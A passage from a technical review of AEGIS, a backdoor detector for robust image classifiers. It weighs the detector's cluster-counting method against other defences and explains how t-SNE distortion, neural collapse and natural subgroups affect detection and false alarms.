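With $\varepsilon=4$, the sum is 16 if the change is concentrated in 16 values and about 222 if it covers all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A class with a backdoor might stand out because PGD concentrates its changes on the corner. But with a robust model, PGD may also concentrate on recognisable parts of the image for clean classes, which would hide the difference. Soremekun and colleagues say their measure is equivalent to counting the changed pixels, but this would be true only if every changed value changed by 1.

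With a budget of $\varepsilon=1$, "Horse" had an index of 1.83, the highest of the ten classes. It was again the highest with $\varepsilon=2$, at 1.61, but never at 3 or above. The index alone does not show whether the changes for "Horse" were smaller or larger than usual, but the pattern across budgets is what one would expect if larger budgets hide a real signal. The experiments did not include budgets below 1.

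The same procedure did single out "Horse" in the standard model, so it has some value as a detector. This also makes it harder to attribute its failure on the robust model to the architecture, since both CIFAR-10 models were ResNet-50s. Architecture would otherwise be a plausible cause, because ResNet-50 is fairly deep and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) found that Neural Cleanse failed on complex, deep networks such as ResNet-101.

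The original method might have failed on the robust model as well. Its search requires a trigger that works on more than 99 percent of images, and the attacker's square worked on only 82.58 percent in this model. The search would have had to add something to the square, making the "Horse" trigger larger and less of an outlier. Wang and colleagues say their results do not depend much on the 99 percent threshold, but in all their models the planted trigger worked at least 97 percent of the time.

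The comparison is therefore fairly weak. One variant of Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in one robust model with one trigger. AEGIS found that backdoor, but it is unknown whether the original Neural Cleanse would have.

### Small triggers for clean classes

Soremekun and colleagues also used their "Frog" patches to argue against trigger reconstruction. The patches worked on up to 84 percent of images in a robust model and on none in a standard one, but they do not give the average. Each patch puts a piece of frog over a seventh of the picture, so a picture of a dog isn't clearly a dog any more, and the label "Frog" may be reasonable.

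*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looks for smaller triggers that work in models nobody has poisoned. It calls these natural backdoors and counts only those no larger than typical planted ones. It examined five ResNet-50s with different degrees of adversarial training on ImageNet. In the less robust models, one search method consistently found natural backdoors that worked more than 70 percent of the time. In a model trained with a budget of 3, another method found one that worked 60 percent of the time.

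Clean classes in a robust model can thus have small triggers too. This is a problem for Neural Cleanse, because such a class can cause a false alarm or make the poisoned class look less unusual. But the paper also finds that adversarial training gives some protection against natural backdoors, though it lowers accuracy considerably. The contrast between 84 percent and 0 in the "Frog" experiment therefore cannot be the general rule. AEGIS avoids the problem in principle, because it counts kinds of translated images regardless of how small a change produces them.

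### Later work

The detection results for AEGIS all seem to come from Soremekun and colleagues, who designed it. They published their code and data, but no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments. No later study seems to have run AEGIS alongside other detectors either, though one could easily be overlooked. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes AEGIS as the first investigation of backdoors in robust models and notes that it applies only to them, but does not test it.

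The claim that robust models are hard to check has some outside support. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) report that existing detectors do significantly worse when the attacker has trained the backdoored model adversarially. They also write that all previous methods assume standard training, but this overlooks AEGIS.

Their own method, TRODO, resembles translation in its first steps. It takes images that belong to none of the classes, for example clean training images distorted so heavily that they no longer show anything recognisable. For each one it records the classifier's highest class probability, uses PGD to raise that probability within a limited budget, and records it again. The score for the model is the average increase:

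$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_y p(y\mid x_i^*)-\max_y p(y\mid x_i)\Big),$$

where $x_i$ is the distorted image and $x_i^*$ is the same image after PGD. A known clean model serves as the reference. The budget is the smallest one that raises its average probability to 0.5, and the scores on that model also set the threshold for an alarm. Mirzaei and colleagues expect a backdoored model to score higher because the trigger has left regions where it is confident without good reason. They expect this to hold for robust models too, since adversarial training protects only images that resemble the training data.

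TRODO's reported overall accuracy is 90.7 percent when the user has a few clean training images and 79.4 percent when the user has none, on a range of models with eight kinds of attack. These figures are not comparable with AEGIS's 11 out of 12, because the models and attacks are different. TRODO also reduces the whole model to a single number, which can show that something is wrong. It does not sort the images of a class into kinds, so it cannot show whether the classifier has learned "Sneaker" as one thing or several.

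## What a count of clusters can and cannot show

AEGIS counts the kinds of translated images in a class by clustering them on a t-SNE map rather than in the classifier's features. The count therefore depends on the map, the clustering method and chance as well as on what the classifier has learned. Soremekun and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee for AEGIS, so the claim that its clusters correspond to learned distributions rests on experiments and on how t-SNE behaves.

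### What the map distorts

t-SNE keeps neighbours together, but the distance between two clusters on its map is a poor guide to the distance between them in the features. Suppose t-SNE has set an image's width $\sigma_i$ to 1, and its near neighbours are at distance 1. An image at distance 10 then gets less than $10^{-21}$ times the probability of a near neighbour, and an image at distance 100 gets less still. Both values are zero for practical purposes, so t-SNE has no reason to draw the second image further away. If the translated images with a square happen to land next to the real sneakers, it doesn't follow that the classifier treats the two as similar.

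The map also does not show how varied a group is. If all the distances within an isolated group grow tenfold, t-SNE makes each $\sigma_i$ ten times larger and the probabilities stay the same. A tight group and a loose one with equal numbers of images therefore appear about the same size. This helps mean shift, which uses a single bandwidth for the whole map, but nobody can tell from the map whether the images with the square are nearly identical or quite diverse.

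Gaps are harder to interpret, because t-SNE can both exaggerate and hide them. Suppose a class has two groups of 500 images, with centres 8 apart, and 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a group. Two images are typically 32 apart if they are from the same group and 33 apart if they are from different groups, a difference of only 3 percent. But with a perplexity of 30, t-SNE assigns roughly 94 percent of an image's neighbour probability to other images in its group, so it would probably draw two separate islands.

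If the centres are 4 apart instead, that share falls to roughly 68 percent, and the islands would probably merge. The groups are still quite distinct, since a cut halfway between the centres would sort almost 98 percent of the images correctly. Whether a gap appears thus depends on how the distance between groups compares with the variation in all the other features, most of which may have nothing to do with the trigger.

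t-SNE can also break up a single group. Its pull between two true neighbours varies with their distance $d$ on the map as $d/(1+d^2)$. At a distance of 50, the pull is only about a twenty-fifth of its strength at a distance of 1. If random starting positions put part of a group on the far side of another group, the pull may be too weak to bring it back, and mean shift will then count the group twice.

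To check whether a gap between two clusters is an artefact of the map, a user can find the ten nearest neighbours, in the original features, of each image in the suspicious cluster. If many of those neighbours are in the other cluster, the gap is probably an artefact. Soremekun and colleagues do not report such a check.

### What happened without t-SNE

They tested other ways of drawing the map and counting the clusters on two robust CIFAR-10 models with visible triggers. One test replaced t-SNE with principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the features onto the directions in which they vary most. Two others kept t-SNE but replaced mean shift. The table gives the number of clusters for the target class, "Horse", and for the other nine classes.

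| Method | One square: "Horse" | One square: other classes | Two squares: "Horse" | Two squares: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and mean shift | 3 | 2 each | 3 | 2 each |
| PCA and mean shift | 2 | 2 each | 2 | 2 each |
| t-SNE and affinity propagation | 105 | 17 to 196 | 21 | 20 to 143 |
| t-SNE and HDBSCAN | 3 | 3 for "Cat", 2 for the rest | 3 | 2 each |

With PCA, every class had exactly two clusters, and AEGIS missed both backdoors. Soremekun and colleagues attribute this to non-linear data, which PCA handles badly. That may be right, but PCA can also lose a linear separation if other features vary more.

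Suppose the translated images have three features and form two groups of 250. On the first feature, the groups average $-1$ and $+1$, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. The other two features have standard deviations of 3 and 2 and the same average in both groups. Over all the images, the variances are about 1.06, 9 and 4, so a two-dimensional PCA map drops the first feature, the only one that separates the groups. t-SNE would keep most of the separation, because the 30 nearest images of the same group lie within about 1.2 of an image near the middle of its group, while the other group is about 2 away.

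AEGIS has even less room than this to separate translated images on a PCA map, because it also plots real images. The gap between real and translated images probably takes up one of the map's two directions, leaving only one for all the differences among the translated images. Keeping ten components, as Chen and colleagues did in Activation Clustering, would have been a fairer test. Soremekun and colleagues do not state how many components they kept or which bandwidth they used with PCA.

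The opposite reading is that the groups differ only slightly in the features and t-SNE exaggerates the difference. The example with 512 features shows how this could happen, but PCA would also find the groups in that example, because the features vary much more along the line between the groups' centres than in any other direction. Weak separation alone therefore doesn't explain why PCA failed on the real models. Either some other source of variation must have been larger, or the groups must have had a shape that a flat projection could not separate.

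The third cluster is probably not an artefact of t-SNE. In the main experiment, all 84 clean classes in the models with visible triggers or no trigger had exactly two clusters, while all six target classes had more. Random artefacts would have appeared in the clean classes too. The clusters also seem to match the visible difference between sneakers and squares, although t-SNE received only feature vectors. Soremekun and colleagues show six examples of this. Counting the images with squares in each cluster, across all 500 translated images, would have been much stronger evidence.

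A different method also provides some evidence that PCA can lose a real separation. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, cite earlier work in which PCA separated poisoned training images from clean ones better in some layers of the network than in others. When they used UMAP, which like t-SNE builds its map from neighbours, the poisoned images were easy to distinguish in every layer. They knew which images were poisoned, so they could tell the separation was real.

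PCA probably lost a real difference between the two kinds of translated images. The size of that difference is unknown, because t-SNE can produce similar gaps for large and fairly small differences. A clear gap on the t-SNE map is therefore evidence that the classifier's features distinguish sneakers from squares, but only weak evidence that the classifier has learned two widely separated representations.

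### Other ways of counting

Affinity propagation chooses some points as representatives and assigns every other point to one of them. Soremekun and colleagues count its results as a failure to detect the backdoors, though AEGIS's own rule, applied to those results, would have flagged all 20 classes. Comparing the classes with one another wouldn't have helped detect the backdoors either, because the number of clusters for "Horse" was the third highest of the ten classes in one model and the third lowest in the other.

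The paper suggests that affinity propagation grouped outlying points with nearby clusters. That would reduce the number of clusters, but the method found far too many. A more likely cause is the preference setting, which controls how readily a point is chosen to represent a cluster. A low enough preference would have given fewer clusters, but someone would have had to choose it without knowing the right number of clusters.

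HDBSCAN looks for groups that persist over a range of density levels, and it can leave sparse points ungrouped. It found both backdoors and wrongly flagged one of the 18 clean classes. Its agreement with mean shift makes it unlikely that the third cluster is a peculiarity of mean shift. The agreement does not show that the t-SNE maps are accurate, because both methods counted clusters on those maps and would have treated an artificial gap as a boundary between clusters.

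### Repeat runs and changed settings

Soremekun and colleagues also reran AEGIS on the six robust models with visible triggers, changing the perturbation budget, the bandwidth and the number of seeds one at a time. Separately, they ran the whole procedure five times on each model. A detection means that AEGIS flagged the target class, and a false alarm means that it flagged one of the nine other classes.

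| What changed | Runs | Detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 54 | 53 (98%) | 0 of 486 classes |
| Bandwidth | 18 | 17 (94%) | 2 of 162 |
| Number of seeds | 42 | 37 (88%) | 8 of 378 |
| Nothing (repeat runs) | 30 | 27 (90%) | 2 of 270 |

The 54 runs with different budgets are almost certainly repeat runs too, because all the budgets were probably too large to restrict anything. So the one miss in that row was probably due to chance.

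The two sets of runs together give 84 repetitions with the same effective settings, and AEGIS detected the backdoor in 80 of them. It missed the backdoor in the MNIST model with two squares in 3 of 14 runs and in the CIFAR-10 model with two squares in 1 of 14. It found the other four backdoors every time. The overall detection rate of 95 percent therefore doesn't show the large difference between models, and a user can't know beforehand which kind of model they have.

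Soremekun and colleagues recommend running AEGIS several times but do not explain how to combine the results. Suppose it misses a backdoor in 21 percent of runs, as it did for that MNIST model, and wrongly flags a clean class 0.74 percent of the time, as in the 30 repeat runs. If the runs are independent and the user counts any class that AEGIS flags at least once in five runs, the user will almost never miss the backdoor but will get a false alarm for a clean ten-class model 31 percent of the time. If the user instead requires three alarms out of five for the same class, the chance of missing the backdoor is about 7 percent and false alarms become very rare.

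The second rule looks better, but it depends on false alarms being random. A clean class that really forms two groups, or lies close to the threshold for another reason, could cause an alarm in most runs. None of these tests included a clean model, so they don't directly show how stable the counts are when there is no backdoor.

The number of seeds mattered more than the other settings. All five misses came with 400 seeds or fewer. The size of the t-SNE map may partly explain this, because maps with fewer points usually cover a smaller area. If Soremekun and colleagues kept the bandwidth fixed as they reduced the number of seeds, the clusters would have been closer together relative to the bandwidth, and mean shift would have merged them more often. Recomputing the bandwidth for each map would show how much of the effect this explains.

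The 97 percent detection rate (70 out of 72) that Soremekun and colleagues reported in 2020 also comes from these runs. It combines the first two rows of the table, 53 detections out of 54 and 17 out of 18.

Ten of the twelve settings for each of the six models were effectively the default. Nine changed only the budget, which makes no difference, and one of the three that varied the bandwidth used its default value.

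If the 72 cases were independent models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 90 to 99.7 percent. The main experiment found the backdoor in all six models, which gives an interval from 54 to 100 percent. The smaller sample is the relevant one for judging whether AEGIS would work on a new model.

### Three clusters or four

All the detection rates so far are based on whether a class has more than two clusters. If a robust model learned exactly one representation for each distribution, a class poisoned with a single trigger should have three clusters, including the one for the real images.

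The poisoned "Sneaker" class had four clusters, and so did "Horse" in the CIFAR-10 model with two squares. One of the "Horse" clusters might contain images with only one of the squares, but this cannot explain the fourth cluster for "Sneaker", because its trigger was a single square.

The number of clusters isn't stable for a given model. Both versions of the paper list four clusters for "Horse" in the CIFAR-10 model with two squares, but the later version's comparison with PCA and the other clustering methods gives three, apparently for the same model and settings. Only two models appear in both the list and the comparison, and the counts differ for one of them. Soremekun and colleagues do not publish the counts from the repeat runs, so the 27 detections out of 30 could include many changes from three to four.

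In the paper's description of the results, which is more cautious than the claim, a target class has one cluster for the training images and "at least two clusters for the translated images". This description fits the data, but it only links a backdoor to an unusual number of clusters. A user who finds three clusters cannot conclude, for example, that the attacker used only one trigger.

### Counting with a mixture model

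A better-founded count would use the original features and a stated rule for when an extra group is justified. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, do this as the first stage of a defence called cluster impurity. They take the last hidden layer's features for all the training images of a class and fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the class as a sum of $K$ normal distributions. They choose $K$ by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

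$$\mathrm{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln\hat L,$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $m$ is the number of parameters in the mixture and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The preferred $K$ is the one with the lowest BIC. Another normal distribution always improves the fit, but BIC accepts it only if the improvement outweighs the cost of its parameters.

Tests of the defence on CIFAR-10 used triggers that change a single pixel. In one example, BIC selected 18 clusters across the ten classes, and only one stood out as poisoned. The other 17 were spread over ten classes, so the clean images of at least one class must have formed more than one cluster. A rule that flagged every class with more than one cluster would probably have raised several false alarms.

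Xiang and colleagues therefore use a second stage to decide which clusters are poisoned. They blur every image in a cluster by averaging neighbouring pixels and check whether the classifier's output changes. Clean images mostly keep their label, while many poisoned images lose the effect of the altered pixel and return to their source class. When all the poisoned images came from one source class, the defence caught at least 96 percent of them at every trigger strength and wrongly removed fewer than 0.5 percent of the clean images.

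Activation Clustering caught 62 to 85 percent, even though Xiang and colleagues gave it the poisoned class and specified which of its two clusters to remove. They suggest that cluster impurity did better partly because it uses all the features, including minor ones that may contain important information. This is relevant to AEGIS's failure with PCA, because PCA discards the minor directions first.

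BIC selects the number of normal distributions that the data support. This may differ from the number of groups, since a single group with a skewed or curved shape may need several normal distributions to fit it. Features are often skewed because many networks set all negative values in this layer to zero.

The number of clusters can also grow with the number of images, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose someone reduces the features to ten dimensions, where each additional normal distribution has 66 parameters: ten for its centre, 55 for its covariances and one for its weight. Adding one improves the BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $33\ln n$. If the sneakers form one slightly skewed group, a second normal distribution might raise the log-likelihood by 0.2 per image. With 500 images, the total increase is 100 and the threshold is 205, so one cluster has the better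 BIC. With 2,000 images, the increase is 400 and the threshold is 251, so two clusters do.

With AEGIS's 500 translated images, the opposite problem, missing a real difference, is more likely. A normal distribution over all 512 features of a ResNet-18, with unrestricted covariances, has more than 131,000 parameters, far too many to estimate from 500 images. Reducing the features to ten dimensions makes the calculation possible, but BIC would then split two equal groups that differ in one direction only if they were at least about 5.7 standard deviations apart. The reduction could also remove the difference altogether, as PCA seems to have done for AEGIS.

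### Testing the clusters themselves

Guo and colleagues state that clustering alone is not enough to tell poisoned images from clean ones, because ordinary variation also splits clean classes into several clusters. Their defence, CCA-UD, therefore tests how each cluster affects the classifier.

CCA-UD begins much like AEGIS. For each class, it takes the features of all the training images and reduces them to two dimensions with UMAP. It then applies DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method. With Guo and colleagues' settings, a point is a "core point" if at least 20 points, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8. DBSCAN groups core points that are within that distance of one another, adds any other points within that distance of a core point, and treats the rest as outliers. It can find clusters of very different sizes without being given the number of clusters in advance.

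This clustering shares some weaknesses with the one in AEGIS because both depend on a map and a chosen distance. Guo and colleagues report that clustering in the full feature space worked less well, because distances become less informative in many dimensions. Since a cluster needs at least 20 points, a handful of translated images with the square could not form their own cluster.

CCA-UD then returns to the full features. For cluster $k$ of class $i$, it calculates how far the cluster's average feature vector $\bar r_i^k$ is from the average $\mu_i$ of a few images of that class known to be clean:

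$$\beta_i^k=\bar r_i^k-\mu_i.$$

CCA-UD adds this difference to the features of clean images from all the other classes and classifies the results with the last part of the network. The difference should have little effect if the cluster contains only ordinary variation, such as a different colour of shoe, but it should move many images into class $i$ if the cluster contains the trigger. CCA-UD flags the cluster when the share of images that change to class $i$ exceeds a threshold, so a clean class can have any number of clusters without being flagged.

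On handwritten digits, CCA-UD detected 96.6 to 98.3 percent of the poisoned images across three kinds of attack, with a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the clean ones. It also worked when poisoned images made up more than half of the class, where Activation Clustering fails because it treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one. In a face-recognition task, where images of the same person vary a lot, it detected 98.8 percent.

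Xiang et al. and Guo et al. both designed their defences for training data that includes the poisoned images, which AEGIS's user does not have. Guo et al. point out that Xiang et al.'s second stage, blurring, works only if it removes the trigger and the attacker has changed the labels. The second stage of their own defence, CCA-UD, avoids both conditions but needs some images that are certain to be clean. AEGIS's user has those, so it might seem possible to apply CCA-UD's test to clusters of translated images.

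However, translation has already pushed those images towards the class. Suppose real sneakers have an average "Sneaker" score of 10 and translated images without the square have an average of 40. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so adding the difference between the two groups' average features to those of any other image raises its "Sneaker" score by about 30. Even a clean model would then classify handbags as sneakers, and CCA-UD would flag ordinary translated images along with those that have the square.

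Copying the suspected square onto clean handbags is a better test for a backdoor than comparing the two clusters of translated images with each other, because the clean images have not already been optimised to raise the classifier's "Sneaker" score. If both clusters have an average score of 40, adding the difference between them leaves that score almost unchanged, whether or not there is a backdoor.

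## Classes that are varied for ordinary reasons

AEGIS treats a class with several kinds of translated images as a sign of a backdoor. But Soremekun and colleagues' claim about mixtures doesn't depend on an attacker, and honest datasets contain mixtures too:

- A "Bird" class includes ostriches and sparrows.
- Some people write the digit 7 with a bar through its stem, and others don't.
- X-rays labelled "Pneumonia" come from two hospitals with different scanners.
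- Someone labels a batch of handbags "Sneaker" by mistake.

If a robust model learned each of these distributions separately, and translation reached all of them, AEGIS would raise false alarms on clean models. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence of tampering the more fully AEGIS's central claim holds.

The three clean models in its tests caused no such alarms. MNIST contains 7s with and without a bar, and CIFAR-10 contains many kinds of bird, so some natural variety evidently doesn't produce an extra cluster. It is hard to say how different two subgroups must be to produce one.

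### Neural collapse

One reason to expect few natural clusters is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Developers often continue training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly. In this terminal phase, each class's feature vectors move closer to their mean, while the means of different classes move as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the directions from the overall mean to any two class means end up about 96 degrees apart.

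The usual measure of the shrinking is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means themselves, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. It compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, and it reaches zero when every image lies exactly at its class mean.

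If collapse were complete, ostriches and sparrows would have the same feature vector, and no clustering method could separate them. Ordinary sneakers and stamped handbags would also share a feature vector, so clustering would miss backdoors as well as natural subgroups.

In practice, the collapse is a matter of degree. It begins before the terminal phase and continues gradually through it, according to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024). How far it goes also depends on training conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists network size relative to the data, training loss and optimisation dynamics among the conditions researchers have studied.

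Robust models can collapse too. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until they labelled all the training images correctly with and without perturbations. The features of clean and perturbed images collapsed towards the same class means, though less tightly for the perturbed images. Some of these experiments limited perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 128/255, almost exactly the 0.5 that Soremekun and colleagues used. Robustness does not require collapse, however. TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images, left roughly ten times as much variation within classes.

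These results are for training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the features of test images do not collapse in the same way, and Su and colleagues found that this failure is worse in robust models. In AEGIS's map, the real sneakers are training images and may lie very close together, but the translated images are new to the classifier, so even a thoroughly collapsed model could spread them out.

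### Fine structure within a collapsed class

Some theories predict neural collapse by treating each image's features as numbers that training can set freely. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, point out that these theories leave out the content of the images. To test whether content still matters, they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and deer with trucks, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels.

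By the usual measures, the features collapsed into five groups. But a t-SNE map of each merged class on its own showed two clear clusters, which matched the original classes. The researchers then used k-means to divide each map in two, treated the ten resulting groups as labels, and trained a linear classifier on the network's features to predict them. The classifier identified the original ten classes with over 93 percent accuracy on test images, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The two clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

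Each merged class would look like a single point on a plot of all the classes, but when t-SNE maps one class alone, it adapts to the much smaller distances within that class.

This is encouraging for AEGIS, which also uses ResNets and t-SNE, but it also makes false alarms more likely, because a class containing both airplanes and dogs is a mixture even without poison. One could test this by training a robust model on the five merged labels and running AEGIS on it. If Soremekun and colleagues are right about mixtures, AEGIS should flag all five classes even though the model is clean. Nobody seems to have tried this. Yang and colleagues' results are for standard training, and, like Chen and colleagues, they told k-means how many groups to find.

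Similar subgroups were much harder to separate. CIFAR-100, a related dataset, has 100 classes that its creators grouped into 20 sensible categories. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the categories, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed on the t-SNE map, though both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs were mixed with lobsters. Random groupings of the same 100 classes gave much clearer clusters.

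This may be why the clean classes in the AEGIS tests did not split. Sparrows and ostriches share feathers and beaks, whereas a sneaker and a stamped handbag, like an airplane and a dog, share little except their label. If so, AEGIS would be safest on classes whose members look alike and least safe on catch-all labels such as "Other" or "Abnormal". The type of network matters too, since Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG, an older design.

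### Hidden subgroups and how well clustering recovers them

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subgroups in the data that may affect a model's performance. The paper's main example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, and 80 percent of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one.

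The probability that the model ranked a random image with the condition above a random image without it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model was therefore worse at recognising the condition in untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

To check whether clustering could have revealed the problem, they then applied k-means to the last-layer features of the pneumothorax images, with two to five clusters, and compared clusters with high and low error rates. Drains appeared in 84 percent of the images in the low-error cluster and 17 percent of those in the high-error one. The same method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The model was unusually good at recognising abnormal images with metal hardware, but hardware appeared in 26 percent of one cluster and 29 percent of the other.

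Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) developed a more elaborate method, GEORGE, in *No Subclass Left Behind*. It trains an ordinary classifier, reduces the features of each class to one or two dimensions, and clusters them by fitting a mixture of normal distributions. It chooses the number of clusters by silhouette score, then splits off small groups that a coarse division would miss. Finally, it trains a second classifier to perform well on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

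The table shows how well single clusters matched known subgroups. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that the cluster contains. The third column gives the percentage of training runs in which at least one cluster reached both values.

| Subgroup | Share of its class | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8, made rare, among digits 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 80% | 54% | 74% |
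| Benign skin lesions without a coloured patch | 48% | 100% | 99% | 59% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 77% | 92% |
| Men among blond faces | 6% | 100% | 14% | 88% |

The skin lesion images contain something close to a natural backdoor. About half of the benign images show a brightly coloured patch next to the lesion. The patch has nothing to do with the disease, but it makes those images very easy to classify. If translation towards "benign" produced one group of images with patches and one without, a user of AEGIS would see almost exactly what a planted trigger produces.

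GEORGE also found the two ways of writing a 7. In 60 percent of runs, it split the 7s into two groups. One was a small, previously unlabelled cluster with many barred 7s, on which the classifier was less than 90 percent accurate. The clean MNIST model in the AEGIS tests produced no extra cluster for the digit 7, but the two results don't conflict. GEORGE clusters real images rather than translated ones, and it always divides a class because it searches for between two and ten clusters.

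Among the blond faces, the cluster that contained most of the men was only 14 percent male, so somebody looking at it would probably not have guessed what it represented. With features from a network pretrained on many more images, that share rose to 93 percent. For digits, a convolutional network separated the subgroups far better than a fully connected one. The clusters therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

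Sohoni and colleagues also argue that if a classifier's accuracy differs between two subgroups, the distributions of their feature vectors must differ to some degree. The classifier's prediction depends only on the feature vector, so it would perform equally well on two subgroups with the same distribution. The bone and joint X-rays suggest, however, that such a difference need not produce visible clusters.

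*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes the opposite pressure. It calls the clustering of features paradoxical, because training makes networks ignore nuisance variables, which are often what defines the hidden subgroup. The example of the two hospitals suggests when each pressure is stronger. Suppose each hospital supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 165 show pneumonia. Knowing the hospital then doesn't help to predict the label, so training doesn't favour keeping traces of the scanner in the network's last layer. If instead 300 of the images from hospital A show pneumonia and only 30 of those from hospital B do, the probability of pneumonia is 30 percent for an image from A's scanner and 3 percent for one from B's, so training strongly favours keeping those traces.

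Real classifiers have made this mistake. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) cites a pneumonia detector that worked badly at new hospitals because it had learned to identify where each X-ray came from. Hospital metadata would make this easy to check, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the information available to developers often doesn't match the subgroups on which medical models fail. Some of those subgroups involve artefacts specific to one site.

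Mislabelled images can form a subgroup if the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, 600 of Fashion-MNIST's 6,000 handbags might be labelled "Sneaker". If the errors are random, the best the classifier can do is give every new handbag a 10 percent probability of being a sneaker, so it still classifies them as "Bag". If the 600 are all the gold clutch bags, the classifier can learn that gold clutch bags are sneakers, and translating images to "Sneaker" may produce gold clutch bags. Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE, after a small change, still worked with random label errors as long as each class had fewer errors than its smallest subgroup had members. They suggest comparing the clusters with a small set of images known to be labelled correctly. Very few of those images should fall in a cluster of errors.

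### What people see in translated images

Since natural subgroups can form clusters, someone has to look at the images. Researchers in explainable AI already do this with translated images, which they call visual counterfactuals. A counterfactual of a cougar photograph shows what would have to change for the classifier to call the animal a cheetah. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, solve the same problem as translation, but with a choice of distance from the seed:

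$$\|x-x_0\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=2$ this is the Euclidean distance, as in AEGIS. They found that Euclidean budgets tend to change the whole picture, including background unrelated to the object. With $p=1$ the changes were confined to a few pixels, often in unnatural colours. They settled on $p=1.5$.

A calculation shows why the distance has this effect. Turning four black pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image white changes it by a Euclidean distance of 2, and so does brightening all 784 pixels by 0.071. With $p=1.5$ the four-pixel change measures 2.5 and the brightening 6.1, and with $p=1$ they measure 4 and 56, so a limited budget favours the concentrated change.

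Eighteen machine-learning researchers compared the three versions for 94 ImageNet examples. They saw meaningful features of the new class in 64 percent of cases with the Euclidean distance, 63 percent with $p=1.5$ and 38 percent with $p=1$. They judged 34, 38 and 24 percent respectively to be realistic. Even with a robust model, they saw nothing characteristic of the class in about a third of the Euclidean counterfactuals. A single translated image is therefore weak evidence, though this matters less for AEGIS, whose user can look at dozens of images from a cluster.

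The counterfactuals also showed that the classifier associated "Granny Smith", a variety of apple, with watermarks. Nobody had planted this association, which came from a bias in the training photographs. Boreiko and colleagues found it in other ImageNet classifiers too. A watermark is small, has nothing to do with apples and can appear on any photograph, so someone judging by appearance alone would mistake it for a planted trigger.

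Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for associations of this kind. They started from the feature vectors $r(x)$ of a robust ResNet-50 and multiplied each feature by its weight in the score of class $k$:

$$\psi_k(x)=w_k\odot r(x).$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis of $\psi_k$ over the training images of the class then splits the score into separate contributions, one for each direction of variation:

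$$s_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+\text{constant}.$$

Ordinary PCA can emphasize a feature that varies a lot even if it hardly affects the class score. Such a feature has a small weight, so multiplying by $w_k$ keeps it from obscuring the features that matter.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the researchers took a plain grey image and used gradient steps to increase $\alpha_l$. They kept the ten results per class that the classifier most confidently assigned to that class. A person looked at these images next to the training photographs with the largest contributions, and marked a direction as spurious if both consistently showed something other than the class's object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

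"Hummingbird" is a typical case. A bird feeder is visible in 15 percent of its training images, and part of one in another 15 percent. The grey image for this direction turned into a feeder without a bird.

Almost a quarter of ImageNet's classes contain at least one pattern that could produce a suspicious group of translated images without any tampering. Not all of these patterns would form clusters, because variation within a class can be continuous. But AEGIS was tested on only three small datasets, and its false-alarm rate on a clean ImageNet model could be much higher than in those tests.

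### A shortcut without an extra cluster

The count can also miss a shortcut. This happened with the horse–zebra classifier that Santurkar and colleagues trained against an adversary limited by the change to each pixel instead of by Euclidean distance. The classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and when they used it to translate zebras into horses, the results were not plausible horses.

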